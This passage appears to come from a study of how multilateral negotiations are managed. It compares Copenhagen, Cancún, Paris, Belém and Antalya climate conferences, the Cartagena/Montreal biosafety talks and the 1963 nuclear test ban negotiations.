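Kai Monheim bases his argument on a comparison of Copenhagen and Cancún. He attended the negotiations as an observer and carried out 55 confidential interviews, averaging an hour each, with senior negotiators from all the coalitions, UN officials and the Danish and Mexican organisers. He reasons that countries' interests and power had barely changed in a year, so neither can explain why Copenhagen broke down and Cancún succeeded. He attributes the difference to how the organisers ran the talks. The journal version of the argument, *The 'power of process'* (2016), is more cautious and attributes "much of the difference" to management.

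Monheim identifies four things that organisers control. They can keep delegates informed and involved, put competent people in charge, and win acceptance for the conference president. They can also encourage what he calls arguing, in which negotiators explain the interests behind their positions, over bargaining, in which they only state them. All of his interviewees said the Copenhagen process lacked transparency, and 97 per cent called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76 per cent described the process as transparent and 87 per cent as inclusive.

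These percentages are less decisive than they look, because the interviewees knew how each conference had ended, and people tend to remember the handling of a failure more harshly. In a review of Monheim's book for *Global Policy*, the Cambridge scholar Joanna Depledge notes that the Danes and the Mexicans used many of the same techniques, but delegates saw the Danish ones as manipulation and forgave the Mexicans their mistakes. She suspects that developing countries, which form the large majority, more readily trust a president from a developing country. If so, a European host could copy Mexico's methods and still get a worse reception.

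Depledge lists other reasons for the success in Cancún. Fewer delegates and campaigners attended, few heads of state were there to raise the political stakes, and nobody expected much. She puts most weight on the groundwork from the previous year. In her view, Copenhagen achieved the political breakthrough despite its dreadful procedure, and Cancún's main achievement was to ratify that breakthrough.

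Monheim accepts part of this. He describes a "stepping stone" effect, in which a rejected compromise becomes the blueprint for the next attempt, and many of his interviewees said they had built on the Copenhagen Accord. Smaller countries also feared that a second failure would move climate bargaining into meetings of the great powers, where they would have no say. So countries had more incentive to compromise, even if their interests in climate policy had not grown.

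Monheim's book compares three pairs of negotiations: Copenhagen and Cancún, the biosafety talks in Cartagena and Montreal, and the WTO conferences in Seattle and Doha. In every pair, a badly run meeting failed and a well-run one then succeeded, so it is hard to tell whether the second succeeded because of better management or because negotiators had learned from the first. A pair in which a well-run failure came before a badly run success would be more informative. Mexico would have presided in 2009 if it had not swapped hosting years with Denmark, which would have provided a different test. Depledge asks whether Mexico could have made that conference succeed or whether the talks would still have collapsed.

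The answer also depends on what counts as success. Monheim's case is good if success means that a plenary adopts a text, since the same substance failed in Copenhagen and passed in Cancún. By the stricter measure of a treaty with binding limits on the largest emitters, both conferences failed, and interests explain that better than procedure does. Monheim himself writes that even a perfect process cannot persuade governments to act against their interests.

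### Paris, 2015

In Durban in 2011, the parties gave themselves until 2015 to write a new agreement with legal force that would apply to all of them. Their model was looser than Kyoto's, since each country would choose its own contribution.

The United States and China also settled much of their disagreement in advance. After months of confidential talks, Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Beijing in November 2014 that the United States intended to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, and that China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Neither promise was legally binding, but the announcement supplied wording for the treaty. Under the climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", which Kyoto had turned into a sharp division between rich countries, which had targets, and all others, which did not. Obama and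 Xi added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", which let duties vary by degree. Delegates copied the phrase into a decision in Lima the following month and later, almost unchanged, into Article 2 of the Paris Agreement.

A second joint statement by Obama and Xi, in September 2015, proposed a common system for reporting emissions, with flexibility for the developing countries that needed it. This addressed the dispute that had required Obama's late meeting in Copenhagen. Tørstad advises hosts to align the most powerful delegations before a conference opens. The United States and China were holding talks on advanced AI in 2026.

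France made several changes to the conference itself. About 150 leaders attended the opening day, gave speeches and mostly went home, so they could lend support without having to draft the agreement. The French team held short private sessions with every delegation and country group throughout the two weeks. According to Tørstad, regional experts sat in to listen and then recorded each country's limits and possible concessions. A Dutch negotiator recalled that the French "did not say much".

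For the informal groups, the French paired a co-chair from a developed country with one from a developing country. They also let the negotiating groups choose their own representatives, which was the main difference from Copenhagen, where the host had selected the members of the decisive group. The French asked delegations, including some that had obstructed earlier talks, to draft passages on subjects they cared about. This method needed a large and expert staff, which many hosts could not afford.

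By the end of the first week, negotiators had reduced the proposals to one long text full of brackets and handed it to Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and conference president. Pairs of ministers took charge of the main disputes and reported to a committee open to all parties. The presidency then produced new drafts and, by Tørstad's account, explicitly tied them to what delegations had said.

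Fabius took the hardest questions to night-time meetings called indabas, after a Zulu word for a gathering to discuss a serious matter. South Africa had introduced the format at the Durban climate talks. The chair asked ministers and the heads of the negotiating groups to name the limits they could not cross and to suggest wording that others could accept. An indaba is more open than a friends-of-the-chair group because every bloc has a voice, but it is still too small for all 196 parties to speak.

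Other groups formed without the presidency's involvement. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had been meeting privately with ministers from rich and poor countries since the summer. In the second week the group went public as the High Ambition Coalition, with the European Union and many African, Caribbean and Pacific states, and the United States joined it. The coalition pressed for a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, which the small islands had wanted for years. In separate talks, the United States accepted an article on the damage that climate change causes, provided that the accompanying decision ruled out using the article as a basis for liability or compensation.

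Fabius released the final text in the early afternoon of 12 December. American lawyers found a problem in Article 4.4, which said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by setting targets for cutting emissions across their whole economies. According to the Americans, earlier drafts had said "should". In treaty language, "shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" makes a recommendation. A US president can join some international agreements without the Senate's approval if existing laws and treaties already cover the duties they create. They did not cover a new legal duty to have such a target, so the agreement would have needed the Senate's approval, and the Republican majority would almost certainly have rejected it.

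John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told Fabius that the United States could not accept the text as it stood. The plenary was delayed while diplomats checked that China and the other developing countries would not use a change to reopen further paragraphs. A secretariat official then read out a list of technical corrections, one of which replaced "shall" with "should". Fabius declared the agreement adopted shortly afterwards. Nicaragua's delegate had asked to speak before the adoption but got the floor only after it, and complained about this.

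Even Paris, the most admired of these conferences, ended much as Copenhagen had, with a text from the president, a few hours to read it and a last change that a handful of governments had arranged outside the hall. But the delegates in Paris already knew nearly everything in the text and many had helped write it, so they had reason to let the change pass.

Neither attendance nor the presence of leaders can explain the different outcomes in Copenhagen and Paris. About 25,000 people attended in Copenhagen and 28,000 in Paris, according to figures from Benito Müller of Oxford Climate Policy that appear in Sharma (2026), in *Reimagining a Fit for Purpose Climate Regime*. The crowd may have made Copenhagen harder to run, but Paris reached agreement with a larger one. Apart from the French presidency's methods, a much stronger explanation is the understanding between the US and China. But the two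 countries also eventually agreed in Copenhagen, and the plenary still refused their text, so Paris probably needed both the US–China understanding and the French presidency's methods.

### Which terms came from which room

| Term | Where it took shape | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year for developing countries | Copenhagen leaders' group, 2009 | Political commitment, then conference decisions; not in a treaty |
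| Outside "consultations and analysis" of developing countries' actions | US meeting with BASIC leaders, 2009 | Political commitment, then conference decisions |
| Duties "in the light of different national circumstances" | US–China announcement, 2014 | Treaty text that guides how parties apply the agreement |
| Reporting rules with flexibility for countries that need it | US–China statement, 2015 | Binding |
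| Efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C | Small islands, then the High Ambition Coalition | Treaty aim, with no set share for any country |
| No basis for liability or compensation | Talks between the United States and small islands | Conference decision alongside the treaty |
| Economy-wide targets for developed countries | Huddle before the closing plenary | Recommendation in the treaty ("should") |
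| A new national plan every five years | Negotiations open to all parties, 2012 to 2015 | Binding |

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but its legal duties are mostly procedural. Each party must prepare a national plan, submit a new one every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving its plan, and report its emissions and progress. A party has no legal duty to meet the target in its plan. Developed countries must provide finance to developing ones, in line with their existing duties under the convention, but the treaty does not specify an amount.

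The deal between the US and Chinese presidents made the Paris Agreement possible, though limits on what their governments would accept weakened it. Obama did not need Senate approval, so the United States and China could join together in September 2016. The agreement entered into force that November, less than a year after its adoption, and had 195 parties by late 2025. But later presidents could also leave without Senate approval, and the United States withdrew in 2020, returned in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026.

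### Belém, 2025

The treaty-making phase is over, and the annual conferences now deal with carrying out the Paris Agreement. They have also grown, and the one in Belém, Brazil, registered more than 56,000 people on site. At a seminar in New Delhi in March 2026, Müller argued that meetings this large give negotiators fewer of the chance encounters that help build consensus. He would hold the negotiations separately in Bonn, in a centre with room for about 5,000, and put the summits and trade fairs elsewhere.

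On 14 November, an ordinary day at the Belém talks, the presidency consulted on disputed subjects while co-facilitators went through drafts line by line and some delegates met in "informal informals", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 November 2025* (2025). The organisers had scheduled fifteen informal consultations for that evening, too many for a delegation of three or four people to cover.

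Brazil relied on consultations run by the presidency to get the conference started. Countries had proposed eight additional agenda items, and a dispute over them could have delayed the opening for days. Instead, the parties adopted the agenda without the controversial items, and the presidency held open consultations on four of them, which covered finance from developed countries, trade measures and the shortfall in national plans. The consultations produced the main political text, the "Mutirão decision", named after an Indigenous word for collective work. More than 80 countries wanted it to address the phase-out of fossil fuels, but they failed to get this included. The Brazilian president announced that he would write a plan on the subject himself, which would not require consensus but would lack the authority of the conference.

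The process became less open towards the end, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Groups representing researchers complained that second-week discussions had moved behind closed doors. Late that week, the presidency tabled its own list of 59 indicators for measuring how well countries adapt to climate change. Experts and delegates had worked on such a list for two years. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, negotiating as Grupo Sur, protested that parties had taken no part in drawing up the new one.

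President André Corrêa do Lago then gavelled the indicators through the closing plenary while several delegations had their flags up. Panama, Uruguay and others protested, and he suspended the meeting for more than an hour. He returned and apologised for not having known about the points of order, but the secretariat had confirmed that the decision stood. He suggested further work on the indicators the next June and asked the secretariat to draw up best practices for presiding. Unlike Bolivia in Cancún, the objectors in Belém were a sizeable group, and nobody had ruled on their objection before he gavelled the decision through.

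### Antalya, 2026

Türkiye and Australia shared the next presidency, after a long contest over which would host. Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister, presided over the conference in Antalya, and Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, led the negotiations. In March 2026 the outgoing and incoming presidencies consulted heads of delegation and group chairs online, in two sessions to suit different time zones (UNFCCC, *Virtual informal consultations on taking stock of the COP 30 outcomes*, 2026).

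In October the two presidencies, Türkiye and Australia, announced that they wanted a cover decision, a text giving the conference's overall political message. A presidency usually resorts to one late in the talks, when the agenda items are stuck or an important subject has no place on the agenda. This time the presidencies invited every negotiating group to say what it should contain. *El fracaso de Antalya* (Tavera and Parra, 2026) reports Uruguay's chief negotiator, María Fernanda Souza, as saying that all the parties then submitted everything they thought necessary, and critics as saying that the cover decision took time away from the regular negotiations. The text was meant to be short but grew to 98 paragraphs.

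The Antalya consultations followed much of the advice researchers had drawn from Copenhagen, but the resulting text was harder to agree on. Open consultation lets a presidency learn what each government wants, but someone must then decide what to leave out. Governments whose requests are dropped may feel worse treated than if nobody had asked them.

Kurum announced that pairs of ministers would handle the main political disputes in the second week, alongside continuing technical work and the presidency's own consultations. He also planned a "Divan", where all the ministers would talk together without negotiating text, so that everyone would hear the same thing. *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (Kung, 2026) describes an argument the same night about consultations on reforming the climate process. Russia objected that the parties had never agreed to move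 the subject to a high political level. Egypt and Saudi Arabia complained that nobody had explained the purpose of the consultations, while the United Kingdom and a group of Latin American countries wanted them to continue.

The final days were much less open. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the parties saw no new texts from Thursday 19 November until early Sunday, and that several developing-country groups said nobody had consulted them in that time. On Saturday evening the European Union and some island states and least developed countries told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without a reference to the fossil fuel plan begun by Brazil. Negotiators from other developing countries then told the Australians that they would not accept a voluntary initiative in a formal decision. After the texts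 came out, a smaller group that included the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Fiji and Panama tried to resolve the remaining issues. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, rely on unnamed sources and blame the EU, so the motives they describe are less certain than the sequence of meetings.

The EU rejected the "Antalya Pact" in the closing plenary on 22 November, saying that it did too little about fossil fuels. Kurum told delegates that the deal had not won approval (McFarlane and Hobson, 2026, *COP31 climate talks break down as EU and others reject deal*). The United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries also rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), while many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including a proposed target of $120 billion a year for adapting to climate change.

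Press reports suggested that as many as 130 countries had blocked the pact, but that was the number that had backed a letter asking for a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Jen Iris Allan, a political scientist who was in the hall, writes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that far fewer objected on the floor. They included the EU, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Norway.

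Allan also describes a clear difference in treatment. The EU spoke at length against the pact, but Kurum cut off Ghana's minister, who was speaking for the 54 countries of the African Group, after about a minute so that he could finish introducing the text. Kurum apologised and the minister began again. The African Group was willing to support the pact but objected to parts of it. Later, while the Arab Group was speaking, the EU delegation left to give its account to reporters outside.

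Tavera and Parra compare Antalya with Copenhagen, and both conferences ended without consensus on their main text. But most of the governments that blocked the Copenhagen Accord had not been in the room where it was written. In Antalya, the EU and Panama had access to the presidency and took part in the last attempt at a compromise, so exclusion cannot explain their refusal to accept the text. The governments that complained of being shut out in Antalya were mostly prepared to accept it. The parties disagreed about fossil fuels and money, and a more open final weekend would probably not have changed that.

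The failure of the pact did less damage than the WTO's failure in Yaoundé, where one dispute also brought down the reform plan, because the parties in Antalya could adopt each agenda item separately. The presidency counted 36 agreements, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, but many of these put off the difficult questions until 2027. The parties again failed to agree on how to take decisions, so that item moves automatically to the agenda of the next conference, in Ethiopia.

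## The biosafety protocol and seats for coalitions

At the WTO and in Copenhagen, a host or chair decided who could join the decisive talks, and excluded governments objected. Negotiators of a treaty on genetically modified organisms tried to meet that objection while keeping the group small. From 1999, coalitions of countries chose their own spokespeople to negotiate at a single table, and everyone else could watch. Diplomats call this format the Vienna setting.

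### What the protocol regulates

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. The protocol covers international movements of living modified organisms, which are living things whose genes scientists have altered with modern biotechnology. These include modified maize kernels but not the oil pressed from them.

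The central rule is a procedure called advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country in writing. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to approve the shipment, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Its silence does not count as consent. It may refuse a shipment even when the harm is scientifically uncertain, which lawyers call the precautionary approach.

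A lighter procedure applies to modified crops shipped as food, animal feed or raw material for processing. A government that approves such a crop for its own market tells the others through an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and each importing country then decides under its own laws whether to import it. The advance procedure does not apply to organisms in transit or in closed laboratories, and the protocol does not cover human medicines that are covered by other international agreements.

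### The collapse in Cartagena

A working group open to all governments had been drafting the protocol since 1996 under Veit Koester, a Danish official. When it met in Cartagena, Colombia, on 14 February 1999, 30 articles were still unresolved, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety (BSWG-6)* (1999). The main disputes were about trade. Grain exporters did not want the full approval procedure to apply to bulk shipments, and they feared that governments would use precaution as an excuse to protect their own farmers. They also wanted a clause preserving rights under existing agreements, especially WTO agreements. Other governments thought such a clause would stop them from refusing risky imports.

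Koester moved the disputes from open sub-groups to a "Friends of the Chair" group, whose members the blocs had nominated. On the Thursday he issued his own compromise text. At the weekend Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who was to preside over the protocol's adoption, convened a still smaller "Friends of the Minister" group with a few selected countries. Many delegates complained that they no longer knew what was going on. The working group forwarded the chair's text on 22 February, but more than 50 countries expressed reservations, and Mauritius protested that delegates had never had a chance to discuss it. Koester replied that the negotiations had been transparent.

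With some delegations threatening to walk out, Mayr changed his approach. He first proposed a group of four to six spokespeople, which Ecuador, Norway and Ethiopia considered too small. Mexico and China suggested seats for the UN's regional groups. That would have put Argentina and Brazil in the same group, although they wanted different things from the protocol. Mayr settled on ten seats, divided mostly among coalitions that had formed around shared interests, and each spokesperson could bring two advisers.

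| Coalition | Members | Seats in Cartagena | Spokespeople's countries in Vienna | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, United States, Uruguay | 2 | Canada, Argentina | Light rules for grain; trade rights left intact |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries, including Brazil, China and India | 4 | Ethiopia, Brazil | Prior approval as the rule for all modified organisms |
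| European Union | Its member states | 1 | European Commission, Finland | Right to refuse imports as a precaution |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Countries of the region, including Russia | 1 | Hungary, Russia | Prior approval for all modified organisms |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland; later New Zealand and Singapore | 1 | Switzerland, Norway | Middle ground between exporters and importers |

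Central America and the Caribbean had the tenth seat, and later joined the Like-Minded Group.

The ten negotiated through Tuesday and into the early hours of Wednesday before a standing-room-only crowd of other delegates. The EU offered a package that would have postponed the question of how the approval procedure applied to grain, replaced the clause on existing trade rights with a vaguer sentence in the preamble, and dropped the paragraph that let importers refuse a shipment without full scientific certainty. Every coalition except the Miami Group supported it. Canada, speaking for the Miami Group, proposed suspending the conference, and the plenary agreed before dawn. "All agreed, all compromised, but for one small group of countries," said Tewolde Egziabher of Ethiopia, according to the farming campaign group GRAIN.

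The new format therefore failed on its first use, but some experienced negotiators left elated at how open it had made the last days. One told Earth Negotiations Bulletin, "At least, we all saw for ourselves how hard everyone tried."

### Six sides of a table

Mayr met the coalitions' spokespeople in Montreal on 1 July 1999 and promised to send all governments the minutes and correspondence from his consultations. The next round took place in Vienna from 15 to 19 September. About 300 representatives of more than 115 governments attended, along with 70 observers, according to BRIDGES Weekly Trade News Digest (1999).

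Each coalition spent the first two days meeting separately. This mattered most to the Like-Minded Group because its members had no other chance to meet between sessions, whereas the EU and the Miami Group met often. On the third day, the coalitions consulted each other informally. According to *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, an official history of the talks by the CBD Secretariat, Mayr chaired the last two days at a hexagonal table, with one side for himself and one for each of the five coalitions. Each coalition had one spokesperson and one alternate. The other delegates sat behind their coalition's spokesperson, rather than in alphabetical order by country, so they could consult one another during the discussion.

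At the start of each session, the spokespeople drew coloured balls from a bag to settle the speaking order. With only five speakers, Mayr could go round the table several times and question each one until their position was clear. In *The 'Cartagena/Vienna setting'*, an account for Third World Network, Chee recalls that the exchanges became franker and that governments found it harder to hide behind empty statements. Campaigners and industry representatives could also follow the talks, some over an audio link in a neighbouring room.

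Mayr also asked the coalitions to agree on concepts before they discussed wording. His summary, published by the CBD Secretariat as *Informal Consultations on Biosafety Protocol* (1999), describes how this worked for grain. The Compromise Group wrote a short paper on an alternative to the approval procedure and revised it after hearing the others. A small contact group from all five coalitions then turned it into a list of points, such as a duty to tell other countries about domestic approvals through the database. Mayr circulated a draft before the final meeting, and François Pythoud, a Swiss official who chaired the contact group on grain at that meeting, writes in *Commodities* that the draft included the Compromise Group's text.

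The coalitions made less progress on other issues. They agreed that the protocol and other international agreements had equal status, but added that this did not prejudice anyone's position on the disputed trade clause. They made no progress on the protocol's scope because most of them needed time to study a new proposal from the Like-Minded Group.

### Adoption in Montreal

The final round began in Montreal on 20 January 2000. More than 750 people took part, representing 133 governments as well as industry, science and campaign groups. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), Mayr allowed no more than two contact groups to meet at once, which helped small delegations. Any government could attend them, and their chairs reported back to the coalitions' table, sometimes twice a day. Observers and the press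 could watch the sessions at the table.

The last compromises came from private meetings. Mayr asked the group chairs for a clean text by 2 a.m. on the Friday, and talks between pairs of coalitions continued until 5:45. Later that morning he warned that he would put his own text to the plenary at 4 p.m. if there was no consensus. He then postponed the plenary three times while he consulted the coalitions privately about precaution and trade law. *From logics to procedures* (Orsini and Compagnon, 2013), a study of this and a later negotiation under the same convention, also emphasises the relationships that delegations built in series of closed meetings with selected participants.

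The final dispute was over the paperwork for grain shipments, though some delegates had expected it to be over precaution or trade law. Governments could interpret vague wording on those subjects in their own way, but exporters would immediately have to pay to identify modified grain. The compromise required documents to state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms and left the details for the parties to decide after the protocol entered into force. Mayr reopened the plenary at 4:40 a.m. on 29 January and announced this last amendment, and the plenary adopted the protocol ten minutes later. Unlike most delegates in Copenhagen, those in Montreal had followed most of the text through open meetings for a week.

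### How much credit the format deserves

Monheim's *The 'power of process'* uses Cartagena and Montreal as one of its pairs of failure and success. The comparison is imperfect because Mayr's coalition table was already in use when the talks collapsed in Cartagena. The chairs also came from different countries. Koester was Danish and Mayr Colombian, which fits Depledge's suspicion, raised in *Global Policy*, that developing countries are readier to trust a chair from a developing country. But Mayr's nationality did not stop delegates in Cartagena from resenting the closed group he had picked.

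Circumstances had also changed. Chee, in *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol*, credits growing public concern about modified food during the eleven months between the meetings. A few weeks before the Montreal meeting, the WTO's conference in Seattle had collapsed without agreeing to set up the biotechnology working group that some governments wanted. Some participants in Montreal thought the collapse increased the will to finish the protocol.

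The terms had changed too, and both sides had gained. The Miami Group obtained the separate, lighter procedure for grain and a sentence in the preamble denying that the protocol implied "a change in the rights and obligations" of parties under existing agreements. The other coalitions got the precautionary approach written into the articles on import decisions, a provision the EU had been willing to give up in Cartagena. They also got a preamble sentence denying any intention to subordinate the protocol to other agreements. The two sentences are in tension, and each side could point to the one it preferred.

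These concessions are probably the main reason the Miami Group accepted in Montreal what it had refused in Cartagena. The format let the coalitions find the trades and made the result acceptable to the more than one hundred governments that had not spoken at the table. It also made obstruction visible, and in Chee's view the open sessions exposed and even isolated the Miami Group's largest exporters.

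### What a seat for a coalition leaves unsolved

A spokesperson can only make a deal that the coalition will honour. The InforMEA glossary on environmental treaties defines the Vienna setting as a meeting of one or two people from each major group who have a mandate to settle on its behalf. The Like-Minded Group met this condition by agreeing to speak with one voice, which required long internal meetings. The Compromise Group did not insist on a common position, so Mexico could press for liability rules that other members did not support. That suited a group of mediators, but it would have made the group's promises less reliable if the outcome had depended on them. As in the Green Room, a coalition member that disagrees with its coordinator has few ways to say so at the table.

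The coalitions with equal seats also differed in size and resources. In Vienna, the six governments of the Miami Group had as many spokespeople as the hundred or more in the Like-Minded Group. This reflected a coalition's power to block consensus rather than the number of people it represented. According to Chee, the United States often sent more delegates to earlier sessions than an entire developing region did. Contact groups in Montreal had no interpreters and worked on English drafts, and the Like-Minded Group sometimes met in the plenary hall without microphones, so its members had to shout. Voluntary donations paid for most of the meetings, and Chee attributes the shortage of money to a few rich countries that had not wanted a protocol. She concludes that the process was fairer but powerful interests still prevailed in many ways.

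Broad consent at adoption does not guarantee cooperation later. Lim (2025) reports in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* that at a meeting in Panama in October 2025, a small minority of the protocol's own parties blocked work on further guidance for assessing risks.

The largest gap is that the main exporters are absent. The United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry, had never ratified the biodiversity convention, and only parties to the convention can join the protocol. It could negotiate but had no formal say in the plenary's decision, so it exerted its influence through its five allies, with Canada and Argentina speaking for the group in Vienna. Frank Loy, who led the US delegation, said in *Press Statement Upon Adoption of the Biosafety Protocol* (2000) that the United States had worked hard for an agreement it could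 support, and he called the text a major improvement on the Cartagena draft. The U.S. State Department told the public that the protocol "in no way changes" countries' rights and obligations under the WTO.

The protocol entered into force on 11 September 2003, after 50 ratifications, and had 173 parties in July 2026, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). The United States and Australia never signed it. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but did not ratify, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. The other coalitions had made concessions to the six governments of the Miami Group, but only Uruguay has ratified the protocol, in 2011.

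The concessions were still worthwhile because the protocol works mainly through importers. Parties can refuse American seed whether or not the United States has joined, and their trade with non-parties must be consistent with the protocol's objective. The protocol could enter into force once any 50 parties to the convention had ratified it, so exporters could not delay it by staying out, as large emitters could with the Kyoto Protocol. A treaty that relied on producers to restrain themselves would have been more vulnerable to their staying out.

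The exporters still gained a legal advantage by staying out of the protocol. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought WTO complaints against the EU over its delays in approving modified crops, and the EU cited the protocol in its defence. The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because some WTO members, including all three complainants, were not bound by it.

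## Nuclear treaties drafted by the superpowers

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of two nuclear treaties in private, with Britain joining them for the first, and then opened the treaties to every other state. In the biosafety talks, by contrast, five coalitions bargained at one table while more than a hundred governments watched. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states with them promise not to pass them on.

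### Five years of argument about inspections

Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing a public issue in the 1950s. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with almost twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, agreed to pause their tests and began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958.

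The superpowers could not agree on how to detect cheating. An explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect far away, but seismographs may confuse a small underground test with an earthquake. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a meeting in the summer of 1958 where experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested that underground tests were much harder to identify. The data rested on an overestimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

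The United States therefore wanted foreign inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called this spying, and admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The Americans reduced their demand from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev never offered more than three.

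Two informal conversations in late 1962 made the dispute over inspections worse. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, spoke with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, and the Soviets came away believing that he had offered two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and the two sides were still arguing about it the following March.

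Other governments had little influence on these talks. When India proposed a ban without inspections at the UN in 1961, the Kennedy administration replied that the proper way forward was "a treaty among the countries that can test nuclear devices". From March 1962 the talks continued in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which had five members from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a more limited treaty there that would ban tests everywhere except underground and require no inspections. Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963.

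### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 improved relations. Kennedy then sent Averell Harriman, a diplomat whom Khrushchev knew and respected, to Moscow. Lord Hailsham represented Britain, with instructions to accept any three-environment ban the other two agreed on, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Agreement on such a ban therefore depended on the United States and the Soviet Union.

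The negotiators settled the scope of the treaty in one afternoon. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened the first meeting by withdrawing his earlier acceptance of two or three inspections, because he did not trust American assurances that they would not be used for espionage. But he said that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspection, and that he was ready to sign one. Harriman and Hailsham would have preferred a complete ban but agreed at once to negotiate the limited one.

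Each side could monitor such a treaty from outside the other's territory, so neither had to trust the other or admit its inspectors. The negotiators could also work from the August 1962 draft, and a small drafting committee could turn agreed points into treaty language overnight. The ten days of talks in Moscow followed almost five years in which the two governments had learned exactly where they disagreed, and the talks succeeded largely because the negotiators left that disagreement out of the treaty.

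At the first article-by-article session, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted much of the Western draft. According to Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, he agreed to prohibit any underground explosion that spread debris beyond the tester's borders, to forbid helping others to test, and to give each of the three original parties a veto over amendments. He objected to a clause allowing explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, if the original parties consented, and to another allowing a party to withdraw. Harriman needed the withdrawal clause because the US Senate would want a way out if China tested a bomb, so the Americans gave up the peaceful-explosions clause in return for it.

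The Soviets also stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. They had wanted the treaty to name France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, but Harriman thought discussing French obligations with no French diplomat present would be embarrassing. Khrushchev agreed to leave France out of the text but reserved the right to reconsider if France went on testing. The three negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

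### How other states joined the test ban

Any state could join, and Khrushchev wanted as many as possible to do so. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Harriman thought Khrushchev hoped to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world, as the only country refusing to cooperate.

But the three governments did not recognise all the same regimes. The Soviet Union would not treat Taiwan's government as a legitimate party, and the United States took the same position on East Germany's. Harriman's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* describes a long private argument about this on the last day. Hailsham was angry that the Americans had not consulted him about a letter that reopened the matter. The negotiators solved the problem by making all three governments depositaries. A regime could deposit its ratification with a government that recognised it, and the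 other two could refuse the document without challenging the government that had accepted it.

The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, as soon as the three original parties had ratified it. It required no one else's consent, so other countries could neither delay nor change it. More than a hundred countries signed anyway. Most of them had no nuclear tests to give up and gained cleaner air, which explains why their exclusion from the talks caused so little protest.

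China and France, which stood to lose most from the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, refused to sign it. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific, according to Burr and Montford. Meanwhile the superpowers moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. Governments adopted a complete ban in 1996, after three decades of negotiation, but it is still not in force.

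In 1988 six non-nuclear states, Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia, proposed an amendment to extend the 1963 ban to underground tests. The treaty allowed a third of the parties to demand a conference, and one was held in January 1991. But any amendment needed a majority that included all three original parties, and the United States announced that it would block any change, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Gromyko had accepted the original parties' veto at the first drafting session, which only three governments attended.

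### A hotel room in New York

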